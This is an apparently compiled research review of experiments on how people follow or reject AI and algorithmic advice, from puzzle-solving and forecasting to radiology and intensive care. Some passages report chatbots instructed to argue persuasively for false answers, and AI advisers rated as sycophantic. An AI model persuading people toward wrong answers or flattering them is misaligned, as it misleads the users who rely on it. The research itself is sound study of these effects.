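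But pay and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone. With pay and feedback, people's accuracy was 64.2% without the chatbot and 45.5% when wrong advice was available, about 19 points lower. For the others, it was 42.4% and 30.7%, about 12 points lower. Each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so these results are too uncertain to show that pay and feedback made wrong advice more harmful. They do give reason to doubt that pay and feedback reduced the harm, even though people overrode wrong advice twice as often with them.

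In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Unaided accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it, but people who opened the chat followed wrong advice at similar rates, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without. They followed right advice less often under the limit, at 67.4% against 80.3%, perhaps because some ran out of time before entering it. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and found that hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves. Time pressure seems to have harmed people's own reasoning more than it increased their deference.

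### Feedback, and people who were right to begin with

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback without varying pay. Before getting any advice, students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, even a false one. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot built up a record of being right or wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

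In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. Among students who had learned the right answer after each conversation, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right all four times before, and 61% switched if it had been wrong all four times. Students who never learned the right answers followed both chatbots about equally often, at 90% and 89%. These rates are high partly because the students had so little confidence in their first answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

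The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The fifth question was now the one that each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer, and these are the shares of students who gave up the right one:

| The chatbot's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
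| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, students mostly resisted a chatbot they knew had been wrong, but two thirds followed one with a perfect record when it made an error. Feedback helps people judge how good an adviser usually is, but not whether its next answer is wrong, and a good record makes that answer more persuasive.

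Of the students who saw only a one-line message stating the answer, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the effect therefore came from the explanation and the back-and-forth. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, a newer model persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers did so in 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who often had to argue for an answer they had not chosen, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's.

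In the first conversation of the first two experiments, the chatbot had no track record yet. When students felt sure of their own answers, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. People could sometimes recognise a wrong answer if they knew something about the subject, but they usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

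These rates indicate how often a persuasive chatbot can get people to follow it when it is wrong. Everyday rates could well be lower, because an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to win an argument and its users don't have to talk to it.

### Who follows

People vary widely around these averages. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never. Those 170 did about as well as people working unaided, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Almost all of the effect came from the other two thirds.

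The people who hardly used the chatbot trusted AI less than those who used it and scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, but they scored no higher on a short intelligence test. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt a wrong answer, while those with higher intelligence scores or a greater need for cognition were more likely to reject it and find the right one. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion.

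Trust is the most consistent of these predictors. In each of the first two experiments, among people who opened the chat, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice. Intelligence predicted whether they followed wrong advice in the first experiment but did not predict following in the second. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and felt that it had gone well.

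The link with intelligence may also exist simply because people who can do the arithmetic notice a wrong answer, even if they aren't especially sceptical of AI. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), several studies argue that the Cognitive Reflection Test largely measures numerical and other cognitive ability rather than a habit of reflection. A common worry with this test is that people who have seen the puzzle before will also notice a wrong answer.

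### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything to automation bias?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that software does outside the head. In their theory, people keep deliberating when they offload work to System 3 but hardly deliberate when they surrender to it.

The theory builds on the two-system model of thinking, which is disputed. De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that critical assumptions of that model are poorly conceived. The main results can also be explained without a third system, because any theory in which people often take advice predicts that good advice will raise scores and bad advice will lower them.

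Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to stop deliberating altogether. Surrender does cover cases that automation bias leaves out. A student who copies seven right answers without reading the puzzles makes no commission error, but has surrendered the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, makes a similar case for the term by contrasting chatbots with calculators and search engines.

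Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender leaves out that student, however, because it uses only puzzles on which people opened the chat and got wrong advice. People followed the advice in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected it and answered correctly, which was classed as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but were still wrong. This measure counts people as surrendering even if they read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, and as offloading even if they solved the puzzle first, ignored the chatbot and so delegated nothing to it. Surrender, as measured here, is a commission error, which researchers on automation bias have counted since the 1990s.

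It is also unclear what causes surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, adopts the term but points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause it.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to separating surrender from an ordinary rule of thumb. They reasoned that if people follow a chatbot because it seems accurate, showing them its errors should weaken their deference. With pay and feedback, people overrode wrong advice more than twice as often, as that rule of thumb predicts, but they still followed it 58% of the time. Some may have stopped thinking, but others may have read a plausible explanation of a puzzle they couldn't solve and believed it.

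## Do people also reject machine advice, and when is following it the better choice?

People do reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement, most clearly when they have seen the machine make mistakes and when they could use their own answer instead. Otherwise, they often give a machine's advice at least as much weight as a stranger's. Whether they should follow it depends mainly on whether it is more accurate than they are. In studies where the machine was more accurate, people working with it generally did worse than the machine alone.

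### Losing faith in a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which 2,367 people could bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They forecast the percentile rank of real past students among their classmates from details such as test scores and work experience, and the model used the same details. In a practice round, some people made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and some skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their pay for the next ten students, with $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

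The model's forecasts were off by 22 points on average, and people's forecasts were off by 27. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

The other experiments changed the task, the pay or the human forecaster. The last column of the table compares people who saw both forecasters in practice with people who never saw the model's forecasts. It shows the size of the effect as a correlation, calculated from the published test statistics. A correlation of 0 would mean that seeing both made no difference to people's choice, and 1 would mean that it fully determined the choice. Experiment 2 doesn't allow this comparison because everyone in it saw both.

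| Experiment | Forecast | Human alternative | Average bonus, model | Average bonus, human | Effect of seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' success | Oneself | $1.78 | $1.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Students' success | Oneself | $1.77 | $1.09 | – |
| 3a | States' airline traffic | Oneself | $0.48 | $0.31 | 0.12 |
| 3b | States' airline traffic | Oneself | $0.49 | $0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Students' success | Another participant | $1.79 | $1.38 | 0.23 |

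The effect was weakest for airline traffic, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. That wider gap in accuracy may have led more people to stick with the model, although these two experiments also used online workers and smaller stakes.

The aversion is real but smaller than the headline result suggests, because some people had a reason to turn the model down. In the first experiment, about a third of those who saw both forecasters had beaten the model in the practice forecasts. The model's advantage was also hard to see by the standard that determined their pay, which was coming within five points. The model did so about 18% of the time and people about 14%, or roughly 2.7 hits against 2.1 in 15 forecasts. Among people who had seen the model do better, the correlations fall to 0.29, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15, and the 0.09 could be due to chance.

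People's confidence helps explain this. On a five-point scale, people in the first experiment who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence at 3.04 in the model and 2.70 in themselves. Those who had seen both gave ratings of 2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human. Part of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be a habit of choosing oneself when equally confident in both. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Experiment 4 seeing the model err also made people more likely to bet on a stranger.

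### One number, two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same figure, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the true weight. Half were told that it was the average estimate of past participants, and the other half that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates.

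The average weight of advice (how far someone moved towards it, from 0 to 1) was 0.45 for the algorithm's and 0.30 for the people's. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, which is modest next to the variation between individuals. At those averages, someone who first guessed 184 pounds would end up at about 175 after the algorithm's advice and 178 after the people's.

Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the chart position of songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. They also asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

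Labeling the advice as an algorithm's helped in the weight experiment because the advice was almost perfect. If the figure had been off by 30 pounds, the people who thought it came from an algorithm would have moved their estimates further in the wrong direction.

### Why the findings differ

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles do. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen either forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human. In the photograph experiment, nobody saw the algorithm make a mistake. Both results fit the idea that people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. Later papers nevertheless cite the 2015 work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which it never claimed.

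People don't always turn against a machine after seeing it perform, however. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it err. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes research in which people felt more positive about ethical advice from AI once they saw how good it could be. Expectations may explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that their model was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", but it then missed by more than 20 points on average. People who expect little of a machine's ethics, by contrast, can be pleasantly surprised.

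The kind of task matters too, but subjectivity alone doesn't explain when people reject machine advice. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Yet their own participants preferred the algorithm for predicting romantic attraction, which is also subjective. A friend knows the taste of the person asking, while Logg's human advisers were strangers guessing about other strangers. Participants in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) evaluated answers to both objective and subjective economic questions and did not systematically favour the human ones.

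Whether people prefer human advice also depends on who the human is. In one older study, people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. A doctor may well know more than the computer, so this preference could be a judgement about quality. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people were far more willing to take financial advice from a partner than from an AI, mainly because of the emotional bond and the feeling that a partner cares about them. The preference can disappear when the human is a professional they don't know. *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) found that young adults choosing whether to tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm cared about returns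 and had no strong preference between the two.

Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between an algorithm's and another person's. But people discount everybody's advice, a tendency known as egocentric discounting. They typically move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, when moving halfway would usually serve them better. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards a machine's estimate may therefore be treating it as they would a human adviser's.

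A short calculation shows what this discounting costs. Suppose that the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If *w* is the weight of advice and *r* is the adviser's typical error divided by the person's, then

final error ÷ error without advice = √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²*r*²)

and the best weight is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*²). For an equally accurate adviser (*r* = 1) this is 0.5, and for one with half the person's typical error (*r* = 0.5) it is 0.8. The table gives the final error as a percentage of the error without advice.

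| Weight of advice | Adviser's errors twice as large | Adviser's errors the same size | Adviser's errors half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 92% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.45 | 105% | 71% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 112% | 71% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 161% | 82% | 45% |
| 1 (copy it) | 200% | 100% | 50% |

Moving 30% of the way toward the advice reduces the error in all three cases, so it is a sensible policy for someone who doesn't know how good the adviser is. But it sacrifices a lot of accuracy when the adviser is much better, as statistical models often are. Even then, the right blend is more accurate than copying the machine, provided the person's errors are independent of the machine's.

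Dietvorst's participants had no such middle option because they had to rely entirely on either the model's forecasts or the human's. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. Some of the aversion in the original experiments may have been reluctance to give up all control.

### What people prefer and what they do

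People's stated preference for a human or AI adviser is a poor guide to whose advice will influence them. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in November 2026 and described in the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026). Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. Real money depended on the outcome. In all three experiments, the AI's advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

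An earlier conference poster suggests a milder preference for human advisers than "most chose the human" implies. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reported on two experiments, in which 138 and 578 people received advice over 32 and 26 rounds. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average in the first experiment was 56.78, not far from indifference. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. A mild dislike of AI therefore seems to offer little protection against its influence, though a strong dislike may offer some.

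This is hard to reconcile with the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people with a favourable view of AI accepted more of its wrong suggestions. Those workers could check each suggestion against a company report, and sceptics may have checked more carefully. Investors usually can't look up next month's return, so the sceptics among them have less to check. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so their results can't show whether people were right to be influenced by them.

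Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people make a donation decision with real money at stake. Some first discussed it with an AI chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. People rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic. The AI advisers shared more facts, and they gave opinions and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

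People may treat a donation as a matter of their own values, where a better-informed adviser has little to add. The chatbot may also have mostly agreed with people and so left their decisions unchanged, which would fit the ratings for sycophancy. Or its advice may have persuaded some people to give more and others to give less, so the averages stayed the same. Whichever explanation is right, people who find a chatbot convincing have not necessarily changed their minds.

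Human and machine advisers do not have equal influence on every financial decision. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade also influenced people's choices, but significantly less. Musso and Kappes's advisers gave a recommendation, while the advisers in this study held a conversation, where a chatbot can produce more arguments than a person has time to type.

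### When following beats judging for oneself

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. The combination had an advantage when people were better than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

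People can benefit from a machine's advice and still do worse than the machine alone. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person who gets 70 right alone and 85 with a machine that gets 90 has gained 15 right answers, but this still counts as a failed combination. In tasks like that, people can fall short of the machine only if they replace its right suggestions with wrong answers more often than they correct its wrong ones. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence of underreliance when the AI was the better judge, since people would on average have done better to accept its output.

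Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that the studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback. They reanalysed all 370 results, measuring the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between the human–AI combination and whichever partner did better alone. A positive figure means the combination did better.

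| Conditions | Results | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is in the third row, where people received explanations but never learned whether the answers were right. Both rows with feedback look better, but their intervals include zero, so we can't conclude that a combination with feedback beats the better partner. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The direction of the results did hold when they accounted for the factors in the original meta-analysis.

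A person who gets feedback on a few dozen answers can learn whether the AI is better overall, and if it is, following it avoids most of the loss. To beat the AI, the person must also recognise when it is wrong, and feedback did not teach this to the students Jones and colleagues studied. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual trials, people learned to side with a better AI only when the task offered informative signals. Many experiments offer none, so even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the right answer.

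In medical diagnosis, following machine advice can be a much better choice than rejecting it. In a study Microsoft AI published in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

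These scores compare the system alone with physicians alone, but they imply a demanding standard for overriding it. Unlike someone answering yes-or-no questions, a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. If the physician would find it 36% of the time, overriding pays only when

chance that the system is wrong × 0.36 > chance that it is right

which means being at least 74% sure that the system is wrong. For the emergency cases the threshold is 68%. Even a physician who somehow overrode only the wrong diagnoses would rescue about 6 of the 17 hard cases that the system missed, raising the total from 83 to 89. The real number would probably be lower, because cases that defeat the system are likely to be difficult for physicians too. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, and simulated cases leave out whatever a physician picks up from having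 the patient in the room.

The case for following investment advice from general-purpose chatbots is weaker. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the AI tools in a study by its business school recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. This caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility. But the professionals' fees cancelled out much of their advantage. For someone who can't afford an adviser, the chatbot's portfolio should be compared with the one they would have chosen alone.

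### What rejecting good advice costs

In Dietvorst's experiments, betting on the human instead of the model would have cut the average bonus by 22% to 39%. The sums were small, but models have long outperformed people in many kinds of prediction. Dietvorst and colleagues cite Paul Meehl's 1954 review, which found that statistical formulas beat human judges across 20 forecasting studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations. They also cite a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms did 10% better than people on average.

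*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, although better-run firms may be more likely to use algorithms. Experienced forecasters can also give algorithms too little weight. When Logg and colleagues gave the same algorithmic advice to lay people and to national security professionals who regularly make forecasts, the professionals relied on it less and were less accurate as a result.

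In the 100-case example, refusing all the machine's advice gives up 20 right answers, while following all of it means accepting 10 wrong ones. Those 10 are the smaller loss but are easier to notice, because each can be blamed on a bad recommendation. Someone who ignores the machine sees only their own mistakes, and can't tell which ones it would have prevented unless they record its advice.

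## Do trained professionals defer to automated advice?

Trained professionals do follow wrong automated advice, but how often varies widely between studies. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In one experiment, radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. In others, doctors usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the machine, including in many cases where the machine was right.

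A 2012 review of the medical research by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who makes the wrong decision in 20% of cases without advice would do so in about 25% when given wrong advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the review also found that clinicians switched from a right answer to the software's wrong one at rates of 6% to 11%, depending on the field. Some newer experiments report much larger effects, partly because they measure something different.

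### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings and deciding what care should follow. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column is calculated for the 40 later mammograms.

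| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong | Right ratings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying all of them. They accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. The very experienced radiologists did much better on the wrong suggestions and no worse on the right ones, although that group had only five people.

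The fall from about 80% to 20% doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the radiologists might have got fewer than 80% right on their own. The researchers also made up the suggestions and decided how many would be wrong, and a real system's errors might be rarer or harder to spot.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme with and without a commercial AI system. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided, then judged the same cases six weeks later with the AI, which marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm.

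Working alone, the median reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, or about ten. With the AI, the figure fell to 39%, or between five and six, and the additional misses were omission errors.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women when working alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without AI, and only two with it. The AI had marked it too, but with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Because everyone read without AI first, the experiment also can't rule out that readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. They would then catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women, whatever the AI marked.

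The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, takes the results as evidence that a reassuring AI makes radiologists search less, but the drop seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may have looked at much the same things and judged them differently.

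### Physicians with a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

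Physicians offered unaltered chatbot recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

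The course did not make physicians immune to the chatbot's errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it. The trial also had no group that worked without the chatbot, so part of the difference between the groups may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors.

Willingness to revise a decision helps when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. They could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

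Much of the gain came from the first question, which only 12% initially answered correctly. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The chatbot also received a written description of the heart trace, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians seem to have missed. Goh and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the benefit, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

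Nurses and physicians in a later pilot study were worse at telling good advice from bad. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after each decision whether the recommendation had been right. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

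These participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted them less than the right ones. Nurses don't usually make diagnoses alone, so some may have had little basis for rejecting a recommendation. The true acceptance rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

### Doctors who keep their own answer

Doctors also reject a lot of good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy videos. The doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. In most of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

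When the AI contradicted them, the doctors switched to its answer 28% of the time. Radiologists reading knee scans switched least, at 13%, and orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched most, at 44%. The X-ray study also had the largest gain in accuracy, about nine points, even though its AI was less accurate than the average specialist. This is possible if the AI and the specialists made mistakes on different cases. However, the study included only seven specialists, who read 12 images each.

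Dermatologists were even less likely to change their answers. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The table compares the dermatologists' results with those of the people who judged hotel reviews in the study by Schemmer and colleagues. The figures for Cabitza and colleagues are rough conversions from their published odds ratios.

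| Participants | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Switched when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel review judges (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% | 28% |
| Doctors in six settings (Cabitza and colleagues) | about a third | about a sixth |
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 10% | 14% |

The doctors in the six settings were better than the hotel review judges at telling good advice from bad. The dermatologists avoided most of the wrong advice, but only because they ignored nearly all advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were slightly more likely to switch to its answer if that answer was wrong than if it was right.

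In the published counts, dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and in 82 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong. The net gain was 57 right answers out of 5,352, or one percentage point. They would have gained 815 (1,384 − 569), or about 15 points, by always following the AI. The researchers chose how often the AI was right, so the 15-point figure doesn't describe a real product. In this experiment, though, dermatologists lost far more right answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

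Cabitza and colleagues also conclude that doctors should have relied on the AI more. They report that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases, but this figure makes the doctors' reliance look worse than it was. When the doctor and the AI agree on the right answer, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident, so a case where the doctor was already certain and stays right isn't counted as appropriate.

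### Being pulled towards a number

Doctors can also be influenced by advice without adopting it. In the experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Overall, the AI made them more accurate.

The researchers measured automation bias as the rate at which wrong AI advice overturned an expert's right answer. The rate was about 7%, within the range that Goddard and colleagues reported. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without the advice, since people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, rarely give the same figure.

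*Stuck on Suggestions* measured anchoring, the influence of a number someone has already seen, by how closely experts' final estimates followed the AI's figure, whether or not it was right. The AI's figure had almost as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate. Giving it that much weight may not be a mistake, since an independent adviser as accurate as the expert deserves half the weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites an experiment in which general practitioners moved a little more than halfway towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk, with an average weight of advice of 0.54.

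Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts also relied more on the AI when they had less time. Counting reversals alone would not have shown these effects, because an estimate can move further in the wrong direction without more answers changing from right to wrong.

### Why the results differ

In the studies by Cabitza, Küper and their colleagues, doctors committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues, and the nurses and physicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues, saw the AI's suggestion straight away. People who write down a diagnosis first have at least formed their own, and they may be reluctant to abandon it. Pesapane advises trainee radiologists to make their own diagnosis before they open the AI's output.

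But order can't be the whole explanation, because the chest-pain physicians also answered first and many of them still changed their minds. The advice they received came with reasons, and their questions had answers in medical guidelines, whereas a dermatologist who sees a skin lesion labelled "malignant" has little reasoning to assess. None of these experiments varied only the order.

Errors are easier to reject when they are obvious. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, patient charts, and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's recommended doses. The unsafe recommendations were extreme, such as sharply increasing the drug for a patient whose blood pressure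 was already high.

Physicians said they would stop a machine from automatically giving the AI's dose for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's summary includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of "unsafe" may have made physicians look more vigilant than they would be with subtler errors. The physicians moved their own prescriptions about as far towards the AI's unsafe doses as towards its safe ones, so spotting a dangerous recommendation may not fully remove its influence.

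A Milan experiment tested subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports a 36.1% rate of automation bias in these cases when the AI offered no explanation. An error of one category is hard to spot, but it may also matter less to the patient than a larger one.

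Some errors in automated advice also affect the evidence a doctor would use to detect them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug that worked. Most physicians, whatever their attitude to AI, gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. A physician who treats one group more often will usually see more of its members improve, so a wrong classification can seem right.

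Experience generally makes professionals rely less on AI, so they reject more of its correct advice as well as more of its errors. More experienced dermatologists and pathologists relied on it less. In intensive care, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and juniors 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Inexperience may therefore do less harm in a hospital where help is available than in an experiment where each person works alone.

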